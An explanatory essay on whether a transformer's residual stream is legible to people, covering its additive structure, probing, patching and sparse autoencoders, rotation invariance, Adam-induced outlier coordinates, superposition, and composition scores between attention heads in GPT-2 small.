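# Whether a transformer's residual stream is written for later layers and not for human readers

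## The residual stream and the claims made about it

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, including those that run ChatGPT and Claude. It receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position computes a probability for every possible next token. Between input and output, it keeps a long list of numbers for each position. Every layer takes its input from this list and adds its output to it. Researchers call this list the residual stream.

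Researchers who study trained networks also try to read the residual stream, because it may show what a model has computed before any of it reaches the output. But training tunes a language model to predict text, and its score doesn't depend on whether researchers can follow the computation. The conclusion that the stream is therefore written for later layers and unreadable to people combines several claims, and the evidence for them varies widely.

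### One token's path through the model

Take the unfinished sentence "The farmer near the clerks", from the test items in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020). A good model should now give "knows" a higher probability than "know", because the subject is the farmer and the clerks are a distraction. The model here is decoder-only, the design of GPT-3 and most chat models, which means that each position can draw on itself and on earlier positions but never on later ones. The prediction of the verb takes place at the last position, where the token is "clerks", so that is the position to follow. (Assume that each word is one token.)

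The model first looks up each token in the embedding matrix, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. The vector for "clerks" becomes the starting value of the stream at that position. Some designs add a second vector that marks the token's position in the sentence, while others introduce position information later, inside attention.

The blocks come next, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron). An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the stream vector at "clerks" by a matrix to get a short vector, the query. It multiplies the stream vectors at "clerks" and all earlier positions by two other matrices to get a key and a value for each position. It then takes the dot product of the query with each key, scales the results, and applies a softmax (a function that turns scores into positive weights summing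 to one) to get a weight for each position. The head sums the values using these weights, multiplies the sum by an output matrix to bring it back to the length of the stream vector, and adds the result to the stream at "clerks".

Only attention moves information between positions. If the stream at "farmer" records that the subject is singular, a head that puts a large weight on "farmer" can copy that information to "clerks", where it can affect which verb form the model predicts.

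The MLP processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream vector, which already includes the attention layer's output, by a matrix that typically produces four times as many numbers as the stream has dimensions. Each number corresponds to one neuron. The MLP applies a nonlinear function to each number, uses a second matrix to bring the result back to the stream's length, and adds that result to the stream too. After the last block, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax then converts the scores into probabilities.

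Since every step adds, the stream at a given position is a plain sum. Write x₀ for the embedding, aₖ for what the attention layer of block k adds and mₖ for what its MLP adds. After block n the stream vector is

xₙ = x₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ)

Each aₖ is a sum with one term per head. It depends on the stream after block k − 1 at this position and all earlier ones, while mₖ depends on xₖ₋₁ + aₖ at this position alone. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, gives the same formula and treats it as central to the field because it lets researchers split a model's state into contributions from identifiable parts. These parts still depend on each other, since every term is a nonlinear function of the terms before it, so removing one early term changes many of the later ones.

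### The stream as a communication channel

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), an article from the AI company Anthropic, describes the residual stream as a communication channel, and much later work uses this description. The stream performs no computation of its own, and every layer passes its results to other layers through it. Each layer reads from the stream by multiplying the stream vector by a matrix. It writes by multiplying its result by another matrix and adding the product to the stream.

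The stream vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, whereas a single head often works with 64 or 128 dimensions. Two heads can therefore write into separate subspaces (sets of directions) without changing each other's results. One layer can also write different information into different subspaces for different later layers. What a component adds stays in the sum until another component adds its negative.

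Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such cancelling in trained models. Some neurons write in a direction nearly opposite to the one they read. Some heads attend mostly to their own position and have value and output matrices whose product has large negative eigenvalues, so these heads tend to write the negative of what they read. Elhage and colleagues leave open whether these components clear space in general or only delete particular things under certain conditions.

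The stream may have too few dimensions for all the results it has to carry. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. At layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons in the earlier layers and those in the later layers each outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one. Elhage and colleagues called a vector in this situation a bottleneck activation and expected it to be "unusually challenging to interpret". They come no closer than this in the article to saying that people cannot read the stream, and they attribute the difficulty to superposition, in which many results share few dimensions.

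The article contains less than readers sometimes credit it with. It reverse-engineers only models with at most two layers and no MLPs, although MLPs hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer, and it reports little progress on understanding them. It also avoids studying the stream directly, and instead multiplies the write matrix of one component by the read matrix of another and examines the product. It reports no experiment on how training shapes the contents of the stream. Nor does it argue that people cannot understand those contents, since its aim was to turn a trained network into something a person can follow, much as a programmer works back from a compiled program to readable source code.

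*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) restates the channel picture with the condition that an earlier component can influence a later one only where the subspace the earlier one writes to aligns with the subspace the later one reads from. A write to the shared stream therefore does not necessarily reach every later component.

### Four claims

The idea that the stream is written for later layers and not for people can mean any of the following.

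- (A) Later components receive the results of earlier ones only through the stream.
- (B) What components write is shaped by what later components do with it.
- (C) Ordinary pretraining gives no reward for making the stream legible to people.
- (D) The contents of the stream are therefore not legible to people.

Claim A concerns the wiring, and anyone can check it against a given model's equations. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) states as a formal proposition that components in a standard transformer communicate across layers and positions only through the stream. The proposition also covers variants such as parallel blocks, in which the MLP reads the stream without the attention layer's addition. It does not cover some newer designs, including models that keep several streams or weight the outputs of different depths. Nor does it cover models with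 cross-layer key-value sharing, where an attention layer reuses keys and values that another layer computed, so it receives something it did not read from the stream itself.

Even in the standard design, A needs two qualifications. Before a component reads the stream vector, layer normalisation subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation and applies a learned scale and offset. Elhage and colleagues show that every step except the division is a fixed map that can be folded into the neighbouring weights. The divisor varies with the input, so the same write counts for less when the rest of the stream vector is large. "Reading through a fixed linear map" is therefore accurate only up to a factor that depends on everything else in the stream at that position, though normalisation opens no second channel.

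The other qualification matters more when a model generates text. Within one forward pass (a single run from input to output), information moves from earlier layers to later ones, so the first layer at one position cannot use what the last layer computed at the previous position. After the pass, the system samples a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The new token enters at the first layer, so results from late layers can reach early layers through the text, outside the stream. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one token carries less than 16 bits, while a stream vector contains hundreds or thousands of numbers. But a long answer contains many tokens, and a model that writes out its intermediate steps can reuse all of them. People can also read these words, though they may misinterpret them.

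Claim B is about the effect of training. The argument for it starts from the fact that an early write can lower the prediction error only through its effect on later components or on the final scores. Write directions that match the read directions of later components more closely than chance allows would support the claim, as would experiments in which altering a write changes later computation as expected. Material in the stream that no later component uses would count against an extreme version of B.

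Under B, the unembedding must also count as a reader, because every term in the sum reaches it directly as well as through the layers in between. Elhage and colleagues note that the shortest path, from token embedding straight to unembedding, helps the model predict pairs such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". The unembedding outputs a score for each word in the vocabulary, which makes it a rather different reader from a neuron in layer 30.

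We can judge C by the training objective. Pretraining scores a model on the probability it assigned to the actual next token, and no term in that score measures whether a person could understand the model's intermediate vectors. The weak point of C is that training could still reward legibility indirectly, if legible internal representations happened to predict text better than illegible ones.

The word "therefore" in the remaining claim, D, is a mistake, because a lack of reward for readability is not a penalty against it. Tree rings did not evolve to be readable by foresters, but foresters can count them because they are a regular by-product of how trees grow. A language model learns from text that people wrote about things they have words for, and it must end each pass with scores for tokens from a human vocabulary. Its components read the stream mostly through linear maps, which researchers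 can also apply. These facts don't prove that the stream is legible, but they do mean that D needs evidence of its own, from attempts to read the stream and from checks on whether the readings are right.

That evidence will be lopsided, because one verified reading refutes D for the content in question, while a failed attempt may only show that the tool was poor. The answer may also differ between parts of the stream. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across contexts, and they treat human interpretability as a property that only some concepts have. They add that most research looks for concepts that people readily understand. The published successes therefore come mainly from the part of the stream where success was most likely, and they are weak evidence of how large that part is.

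### Tools for reading and altering the stream

Most of the evidence on B and D comes from a few techniques. The oldest in wide use is the probe, a small classifier trained on stream vectors. To probe for whether a subject is singular or plural, researchers run a model on many sentences, save the stream vector at a chosen layer and position, label each vector "singular" or "plural", and fit a classifier that predicts the label. They usually use a linear probe, which multiplies each entry of the vector by a learned weight and adds up the results. High accuracy on new sentences means the property is recoverable at that point in the model. Researchers prefer simple probes because a powerful one can compute the property from loosely related clues, or fit noise.

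A probe leaves the model unchanged, whereas in an intervention researchers change the stream during a run and record what happens next. In an ablation, they remove something, such as the stream vector's component along the direction that a probe found. In patching, they save all or part of a vector from a run on one sentence and insert it into a run on another. In steering, they add a multiple of a chosen direction, often the difference between the average stream vectors for two contrasting sets of prompts.

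Interventions provide stronger evidence about cause than probes do, but their results still need careful interpretation. Barez and colleagues note that a model may have used information even if ablating it leaves the output unchanged, since a second copy or another pathway may have made up for the loss. A changed output is also ambiguous, because adding one direction may disturb several features at once.

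Both techniques usually start from a property the researcher already has in mind, but the sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a small network that learns a dictionary of directions, several times as many as the stream has dimensions, and reconstructs each stream vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the weights in that sum, which pushes most of them to zero. A person or another language model then examines the texts on which a direction is active and proposes a name for it. Many of these directions respond to a single recognisable theme, which individual neurons often do not. But the name is a guess until someone tests it, and Barez and colleagues warn that many of the features SAEs extract may be illusory or play no causal part.

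### Decodable, used and legible

These tools test for different properties, which are easy to confuse because the literature uses "represents" for all of them. Information is decodable if a probe can recover it from the stream. It is used if changing it in the stream changes later computation, or the output, in the way we would predict from its meaning. It is legible if a person can say correctly what it stands for.

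Grammatical number is a convenient test case because the correct behaviour is clear. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) studies how BERT, an earlier transformer that fills in missing words, encodes number and uses that encoding. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* counts an item as passed only if the model prefers the right verb for both the singular and the plural subject, so a model that always favours plural verbs gets no credit.

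If a model passes the earlier test with "The farmer near the clerks", the simplest case is that a probe recovers "singular" for the subject from the stream at the last position, and swapping in the plural value makes "know" the likelier verb. The researchers are also right to call the direction they changed "number of the subject". In this case, the information is decodable, used and legible.

The plural number of "clerks" should also be easy to decode at the same position, since the token there is itself plural, and a person can name it correctly. But a model that handles the sentence well does not use it to choose the verb. So one stream vector can hold two grammatical numbers, both decodable and legible, while only one is used for this prediction. The other may matter later, when the text reaches "they". Barez and colleagues mention a simpler case, in which information left over from earlier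 processing stays in the stream and no later step uses it.

A probe can also score well when researchers are wrong about what it detects. Suppose they train a probe to detect whether a verb's subject is singular or plural, using ordinary sentences, in which the subject usually comes right before the verb. The probe may learn the number of the nearest noun instead and still score very well, and a paper may then report it as a detector of subject number. Testing the probe on sentences where a noun of a different number comes between the subject and the verb would expose the error.

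A model can also use information that a linear probe cannot decode. Suppose it encodes a subject as singular when the values along two directions have the same sign, and as plural when the signs differ. A linear probe fails because no single weighted sum separates the two cases. An MLP is nonlinear, so it can separate them, and the model produces the correct verb form.

A write can also be legible without a successful probe. For a neuron in the last MLP layer, the output weights and the unembedding give its direct effect on every token's score, apart from the final normalisation. If the neuron raises the scores of plural verb forms and lowers those of singular ones, a person can tell what it writes from the weights alone. That write may be too small, relative to the other terms in the sum, for a probe trained on the stream to detect.

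Researchers can show that later layers use information in the residual stream without knowing what that information represents. For example, they can run the model on "The farmers near the clerks", save the whole stream vector at the last position of a middle layer, and patch it into the run on "The farmer near the clerks". If the model's preferred verb changes from "knows" to "know", something in the patched vector caused the change. This doesn't establish which part of the vector was responsible or whether that part corresponds to grammatical number.

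## What training rewards in an internal code

Pretraining adjusts a language model's weights to lower the loss. The loss is the average of −log p over all positions in the training text, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Tracing the loss back from the output to a single early write helps clarify claims B and C.

### How the loss reaches an early write

A neuron in the MLP of block 5 adds hw to the stream vector x, where h is its activation on the current text and w is the vector of its output weights. Layers communicate only through the stream, so a change to w can affect the loss only through later components that read x, including the unembedding.

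Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to x. It is a vector that gives, for each coordinate of x, how fast the loss rises as that coordinate grows. By the chain rule, the gradient for the output weights is hg, and a step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes w by −ηhg. So g determines the direction in which training moves this neuron's write, and g is itself a sum over later readers:

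g = R₁ᵀδ₁ + R₂ᵀδ₂ + R₃ᵀδ₃ + …

Here Rᵢ is the matrix through which reader i takes its input, and δᵢ measures how the loss responds to small changes in that input. Each update therefore adds to w a weighted combination of directions that later components read. If a later neuron reads along (0.6, 0.8) and a larger reading would lower the loss, its term pushes the write along (0.6, 0.8). Normalisation rescales each term and removes the part along the stream vector the reader receives, because the division cancels any change in that vector's length. Heads at later positions also read x for their keys and values, so training can strengthen a write at "farmer" because it helps predict "knows" four tokens later.

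This is a precise version of claim B, but its implications are limited. An MLP usually has more neurons than the stream has dimensions, so its read directions normally span the whole space, and any vector is a weighted combination of them. The derivation doesn't show that particular writers and readers share narrow channels, which researchers have had to measure in trained weights. The updates also average over many texts, so a write that helps on most of them will also appear on others where nothing uses it. Gradient descent doesn't change anything that no reader responds to, so random leftovers from the initial weights can remain there unless weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, shrinks them.

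Training also adjusts the readers to the writers, because the gradient for Rᵢ is δᵢxᵀ, which depends on the vector x that the reader receives. The code that results from this mutual adjustment is a convention, and many other conventions would work equally well.

The same symbols support claim C because they all depend on the text and the weights, not on whether anyone understands x. Later training stages, in which people rate a model's answers, still score only outputs unless developers add a term that rewards legibility. When two codes give the same loss, the initial weights, the optimiser, the architecture and the structure of the text determine which one the model ends up with.

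### Rotating the stream

Some codes give exactly the same loss because they are rotated copies of each other. Suppose the stream has only two dimensions. One component writes (10, 0) and another writes (0, 5), so the stream vector is their sum, (10, 5). A later neuron with read weights (1, 0) gets 10, and another with weights (0, 1) gets 5.

Rotating everything by about 53 degrees turns any vector (a, b) into (0.6a − 0.8b, 0.8a + 0.6b). The writes become (6, 8) and (−4, 3), and the stream vector becomes (2, 11). The read weights become (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The neurons still compute 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 11 = 10 and −0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 11 = 5, even though neither 10 nor 5 is a coordinate of the stream vector.

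The same works for a whole model. Let Q be an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths, so that QᵀQ is the identity. If we multiply the embeddings and every write matrix by Q, and every read matrix by Qᵀ on its input side, a block that used to add W_out σ(W_in x), where σ is the nonlinear step, now adds Q W_out σ(W_in QᵀQx). QᵀQ cancels before the nonlinear step, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, so the block adds its old output, rotated by Q. *ARO* (2026), a paper on optimisers for large models, points out that the embeddings, all the layers and the output head must share the same matrix.

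Normalisation imposes further conditions. RMSNorm, which many recent models use, divides the stream vector by its root mean square. Rotation leaves this divisor unchanged because it preserves length, as with (10, 5) and (2, 11), which both have a squared length of 125. Most versions then multiply each coordinate by its own learned gain, so we must multiply the gains into the next read matrix before rotating. *QuaRot* (2024), which uses rotations to run models with four-bit numbers, states the invariance under this condition and credits the theorem to earlier work by Ashkboos and colleagues.

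LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, a step that does not commute with rotation. Subtracting the mean from (10, 5) gives (2.5, −2.5), while subtracting it from the rotated vector (2, 11) gives (−4.5, 4.5). These results have different lengths, so no rotation turns one into the other. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) gives a formula for rewriting LayerNorm as a centring matrix followed by RMSNorm, gains and an offset. Once the neighbouring linear maps absorb the centring matrix and the gains, the rotation can again be applied without changing the model's output.

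The architecture doesn't give any coordinate of the residual stream a meaning in advance. What coordinate 700 holds may differ from one training run to another. MLP neurons are different because the nonlinear step acts on each neuron's value separately, so rotating those values would change what the model computes.

Rotating the stream makes it no harder to read for anyone who looks for directions in it, although people sometimes take the rotation as a reason to think the stream is unreadable. A linear probe with weights v gives the same answers on the original vectors as a probe with weights Qv gives on the rotated ones. The two weight vectors have the same length, so even a penalty on long weight vectors makes no difference. Angles and distances between stream vectors don't change either. A sparse autoencoder can rotate its dictionary and reach the same reconstruction error with the same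 few directions active. Rotation does defeat a person who tries to interpret the stream one coordinate at a time.

### Why some coordinates stand out anyway

A few coordinates in a trained transformer's residual stream behave very differently from the rest. If coordinates had no special role in practice, the model would spread each feature over many of them, and they would all look much alike. Tim Dettmers found that certain coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and a stream of 1,280 dimensions. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates reached absolute values above 6, their threshold for an outlier.

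Elhage, Lasenby and Olah measured this without a threshold by using kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. It is 3 for a normal distribution and rises when a few values are extreme. A stream vector made of features in random directions should have a kurtosis of about 3. The model's stream vectors had a kurtosis far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when the researchers randomly rotated the same vectors.

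Elhage, Lasenby and Olah then tested possible causes of the extreme values. Replacing LayerNorm with an RMSNorm that has one gain for all coordinates did not remove them and, if anything, made them slightly worse. To check whether floating-point rounding errors were responsible, they rotated a trained model, and its loss changed much less than it does between random seeds. They also trained two models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the components. One model used the same rotation for all components, and the other used a separate rotation for every read and every write. Both performed essentially as well as the ordinary model, and both had streams with a kurtosis of about 3. In the model with the shared rotation, the extreme values reappeared in the coordinates the components compute in. With separate rotations only small traces remained, so the extreme values seem to arise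 only when all the layers work in the same coordinates. By elimination, the researchers suspected Adam, the optimiser that trains most transformers, but they did not claim to have proved it.

Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and of its squared gradient, and divides the first average by the square root of the second. On the first step, this leaves only the sign of each gradient. Suppose the gradient for a two-dimensional write is (5, 0). Leaving aside the learning rate and the minus sign, gradient descent steps along (5, 0) and Adam along (1, 0). In the rotated coordinates from the earlier example, the gradient is (3, 4). Gradient descent steps along (3, 4), which is the same step on different axes. Adam steps along (1, 1), which rotates back to (1.4, −0.2) instead of (1, 0). *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) concludes that two networks that differ only by a rotation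 of the stream give identical outputs throughout training with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), if they see the same data in the same order. Adam doesn't guarantee this.

Caples and Neuhaus, in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, ran the comparison that the Anthropic group had not, training the same 12-million-parameter model on short children's stories with Adam and with SGD plus momentum. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) went above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD. The SGD run needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. They consider it settled that Adam causes the privileged basis.

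It probably isn't. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, trained a series of GPT-2 models with about 130 million parameters and varied more than the optimiser. They built OrthoAdam, which computes Adam's averages in randomly rotated coordinates, and a modified softmax that lets an attention head put little weight on any token. Their results include these runs, where lower perplexity means better prediction:

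| Optimiser | Softmax | Normalisation gain | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | modified | one for all coordinates | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | modified | one for all coordinates | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum (8 times longer) | modified | one for all coordinates | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| OrthoAdam | modified | one for all coordinates | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | ordinary | one for all coordinates | 323.0 | 27.3 |
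| OrthoAdam | modified | one per coordinate | 380.9 | 26.7 |

The last two rows are hard to explain by Adam alone. OrthoAdam doesn't favour the model's own coordinates, yet the extreme values return when it is used with an ordinary softmax or with a separate gain for each coordinate. Kaul and colleagues call adaptive optimisers the primary cause, which may be right in their setting, but the optimiser isn't the only cause. They also show that a model can do without the outliers. In a 1.4-billion-parameter model, OrthoAdam and the modified softmax together reduced the kurtosis at tokens after the first from about 350 to 3 without worsening perplexity.

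Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* that the outlier coordinates rescale the rest of the vector, whereas Kaul and colleagues suggest that they are an artefact with no meaningful content. RMSNorm divides by a quantity that depends on the whole vector, so one very large coordinate shrinks all the others. The learned gain on such a coordinate is often tiny (0.006, for example, where the average is around 1), so the coordinate itself contributes little after normalisation. When Qiu and colleagues capped stream values at 100 or lower in a 2-billion-parameter model, training diverged, and a cap of 1,000 slightly raised the final loss. In a variant with gated attention, adding an explicit learned gate after normalisation cut the largest values from about 2,800 to 430 and slightly improved the loss, so the model needs the rescaling but can get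 it by other means.

The two accounts are compatible. A large component in any direction would rescale the rest equally well, but per-coordinate gains can suppress it without suppressing much else only if it sits in one coordinate. That would explain why such gains bring the outliers back under OrthoAdam. The large component is also a clear example of claim B, because later computation depends on it even though it carries almost no information about the text.

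The choice of coordinates may affect more than a few outliers. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) trained pairs of small transformers on addition modulo 47. The models in each pair computed the same function at the start, but their queries and keys were rotated relative to each other inside each attention head. With SGD, the pairs stayed equivalent up to rounding error, but with Adam they diverged at the first step. By the end, the matrices that determine their attention scores differed by 56 per cent, so Adam had reached different solutions, not just rotated copies of one. Singh rotated only the spaces inside attention heads, so the result doesn't directly show that the same happens in the residual stream. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that Adam trains worse after a random rotation of all the weights, and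 that the effect is smaller when the rotation stays within layers. The models with rotated streams showed no such penalty, presumably because each component's own weights stayed in their usual coordinates.

### More features than dimensions

Superposition is a more serious obstacle to reading the stream than rotation is. A two-dimensional stream has room for only two perpendicular directions, but it can carry three features if their unit vectors are at 120 degrees to each other: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Each vector has a dot product of −0.5 with the other two. When only the first feature is present, with strength 1, reading along the three vectors gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Neurons that set negative values to zero turn these into the correct values, 1, 0 and 0.

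When the first two features are present, the readouts are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The neurons still detect the right features, but at half strength. If all three are present, the vectors add up to zero and the information is lost. The scheme therefore works for features that are rarely active together.

Features interfere with each other much less in a wide stream. Two random unit directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.016 in absolute value, and the number of directions that fit with small overlaps grows exponentially with the width. But the overlaps add up. If 40 other features are active at strength 1, a later layer reading one feature picks up interference of about 0.1. With 1,000 active features, the interference is about 0.5, which would swamp many signals.

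Because the residual stream has limited width, training favours adding another feature whenever this improves prediction more than the resulting interference worsens it. Overlap does the least harm between features that rarely occur together, whatever they mean. A direction for Portuguese contracts might lie partly along one for baseball scores, since few texts contain both. This compact code is harder to read, because a person who collects the texts with the highest readings along such a direction may find a puzzling mixture.

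The difficulty is mostly in finding the directions, since a researcher who knows one can take the same dot product as a neuron. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 collection of responses to an Anthropic paper, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache use compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, to argue that sparse concepts can share dimensions without interference. But exact recovery generally requires a search for the sparsest combination of features that fits the vector, while a neuron takes one dot product and applies a nonlinear function. A single neuron is therefore subject to interference that a researcher might remove with such a search.

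### Why an unrewarded code may still be readable

Superposition would be much harder for people to interpret if models also used elaborate nonlinear codes. But the same-sign code for grammatical number, which a linear probe misses, is also harder for the model to use, because several neurons have to decode it and write the result back to the stream before a later layer can use it as an ordinary direction. If a feature has its own direction, every component that reads the stream can pick it up with the linear map it already has. When many components need the feature, training should favour the linear form because it leaves more neurons for other work. This is a reason to expect linear probes to find much of what models use, though the features they find may not correspond to anything people have words for.

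At the output, the unembedding ties a write's direct effect to particular tokens. It is less clear how much this helps in interpreting the rest of the stream. Elhage and colleagues found in 2021 that in wide models the embeddings and unembeddings were concentrated in a relatively small fraction of the stream's dimensions, leaving most dimensions free to carry results that don't resemble any token.

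Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives a reason to expect more readable structure than this in his contribution to the *External commentary*. He points to tasks that need several steps in one forward pass. For example, the natural way to compute (3 + 4) × 2 produces a seven along the way, although seven appears in neither the question nor the answer. Layers pass information to each other only through the stream, so the seven should be somewhere in it, and Nanda assumes it is stored as a direction.

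Nanda's main example is the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At the token "Jordan", the model combines the current token with the previous one, recognises the name, and uses its MLPs to look up facts such as "basketball" and "Chicago". It does this before the text shows which fact it will need. "Basketball" may help to predict the end of this sentence or a stadium in the next paragraph, and the model has to look up the same concept for other players. Many circuits (groups of components that together perform a task) will therefore write the concept, and many will read it. Nanda argues that an efficient model would use one consistent direction for it at each layer, much as programmers give the parts of a program a common interface.

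The gradient argument supports this step. Suppose that 30 components already read "basketball" along one direction, and a new component starts to recognise another player. For that component, the gradient g contains the direction that the 30 readers share, so its first updates push what it writes towards that direction, without a separate reward for consistency. Separate codes for every pair of components would also take up more of the stream's limited width. With 20 writers and 30 readers, they would require 600 directions, whereas a single shared direction has to be learned only 50 times, once by each component. In this respect, the limited width makes the stream more legible, because researchers can find a shared direction and check its meaning in many contexts.

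Components need to share directions in the stream, but they don't need common coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah trained a model with a different fixed rotation at every read and write, which left its components without common coordinates, and it performed just as well. The model still had one stream, and each component could learn the shared direction through its own rotation.

In his second step, Nanda offers several explanations for a fact he finds surprising, that directions in the middle of a model have anything to do with the output scores for tokens. One is that the direction for a concept is arbitrary, but all the circuits that use it must use the same one across many prompts and updates. Each prompt involves only a few of these circuits and pushes them in a somewhat arbitrary direction. If these pushes tend to have even a small component along the output direction of the matching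 token, that component accumulates while the rest mostly cancels out. With 10,000 updates that each contribute 0.1 along the token's direction and a random part of length 1, the token component grows to 1,000 and the random part only to about 100.

This works only if the average push towards the token isn't zero. That is plausible for "basketball", since the word comes soon afterwards in many contexts. It is much less plausible for the number of characters in the current line, which language models track because it helps them predict line breaks. If many circuits use that count, it should have a consistent direction according to the first step of the argument, but no particular token would give that direction a label. Nanda doesn't expect concepts and tokens to match one to one. For example, he says a model that splits numbers into digits may still have a direction for twenty-two.

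Nanda writes that he had expected consistent directions beforehand. He proposes the accumulation of small pushes to explain results he had already seen, so those results can't independently test that explanation. It could be tested by training small models in which different numbers of components need the same concept, then checking whether the directions become more consistent, and closer to the token's output direction, as that number grows.

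Nanda makes an exception for concepts with narrow uses. If one circuit reads "basketball" only when one specific other circuit has produced it, the two may not use the shared direction. In that case g contains only the read directions of a single circuit, and any direction will work as long as both circuits use it and other writes don't interfere too much. The argument includes no estimate of how much of the stream is made up of such signals. Even these pass through fixed write and read matrices, so a researcher who has found both circuits can look for the direction in their weights. Naming it would be harder, because there are few other contexts in which to check the name and the direction has no reason to point towards a token.

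## How components reach one another through the stream

Any later component could learn to read any direction in the stream, but after training each one reads only some, so a write affects only the components that read its direction. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 144 heads and a 768-dimensional stream, each head computes its values from a 64-dimensional subspace and its queries and keys from two others.

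An attention head picks up a weakened version of nearly everything in the stream, because a vector in a random direction typically has about 29 per cent of its length (the square root of 64/768) inside a given 64-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional stream. To show that two components have a channel between them, researchers need to show that what one writes matches what the other reads more closely than random directions would.

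### Scoring the match between a write and a read

Elhage and colleagues introduced the composition score for this purpose in 2021. For a writer with write matrix W and a reader with read matrix R, it is

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

The bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The product RW describes what the reader receives from the writer, and dividing by the two norms removes the effect of overall strength.

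Suppose a neuron writes along (5, 0) and a later neuron reads along (0.6, 0.8). RW is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3. The norms are 1 and 5, so C = 3/5 = 0.6, which is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. For two single vectors, C is always the absolute value of the cosine, so it doesn't show whether the write excites or suppresses the reader. A cosine of 0.6 is unremarkable in two dimensions, but in 768 dimensions it is about 17 times the typical value for random directions, which is 1/√768, or about 0.036.

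Heads read and write many directions at once, so C² is a weighted average of the squared cosines between every write direction and every read direction. This average can be low even when the heads have a channel between them. For example, if one head writes 64 directions and another reads 64, all with equal strength, C is only 0.125 when all the write directions coincide with the read directions. If one direction coincides and the others are random, C is about 0.039, barely above chance. If one coincides and all the others are perpendicular, C falls to 0.016, which is below chance even though the heads have a perfect one-dimensional channel.

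### Narrow channels between particular heads

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, ran into this difficulty with GPT-2 small. They studied a circuit that earlier researchers had traced on sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". A head in layer 3 (counting from 0) detects that "John" is a repeat. Four inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 use this result to make a mover head in layer 9 attend less to "John", so it copies "Mary" instead. Although these heads were known to affect one another, their composition scores weren't reliably higher than those of random heads.

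The three researchers then applied singular value decomposition, which rewrites a head's matrix as a sum of 64 parts that each read one direction and write one direction. In the example with one coinciding direction, the matching part scores 0.125, while the whole head scores 0.039. In GPT-2, one part of a layer-8 inhibition head, when paired with the mover head, scored five standard deviations above the average for the inhibition head's parts. The layer-3 head reaches the inhibition heads mainly through two parts. But the researchers found no such outlier between a head that marks the previous token and a later induction head, which copies whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Either the channel between those two heads is wider or the method misses it.

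To check whether the model uses these channels, Merullo and colleagues edited the weights and measured how much more attention the mover head gave to "Mary" than to the first "John". Removing the best-matching part of a single inhibition head generally reduced this difference by 7 to 14 per cent, though one of the four heads had little effect. The difference fell from about 0.7 to 0.3 when they kept only the best-matching part of each inhibition head, and to 0.04 when they kept only the part each head writes most strongly. How strongly a head writes something is therefore a poor guide to how much a particular later head depends on it.

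The researchers tested what the channel carries by replacing an inhibition head's output with a vector along the matching direction and varying its length and sign. The sign determined whether the mover head avoided the first or the second name in the sentence, whichever names they were. The vector came from the weights and contained no information about the sentence, so the signal must concern position. Random heads and other parts of the heads had no such effect. Patching the channels between nearly identical sentences removed 97.5 per cent of the model's average preference for the right name but changed its answer in only 35 per cent of cases.

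Longer lists need more than one dimension. Merullo and colleagues gave the model prompts that list several objects and then repeat all but one in a different order, and the model had to supply the missing object. Changing a single inhibition direction could move the mover head's attention only to the first or last object. With one direction from each of three heads, they could place the signal anywhere in a three-dimensional space. Different regions of that space corresponded to the first object, the second object and so on. With around nine or ten objects, the regions became small and began to break up.

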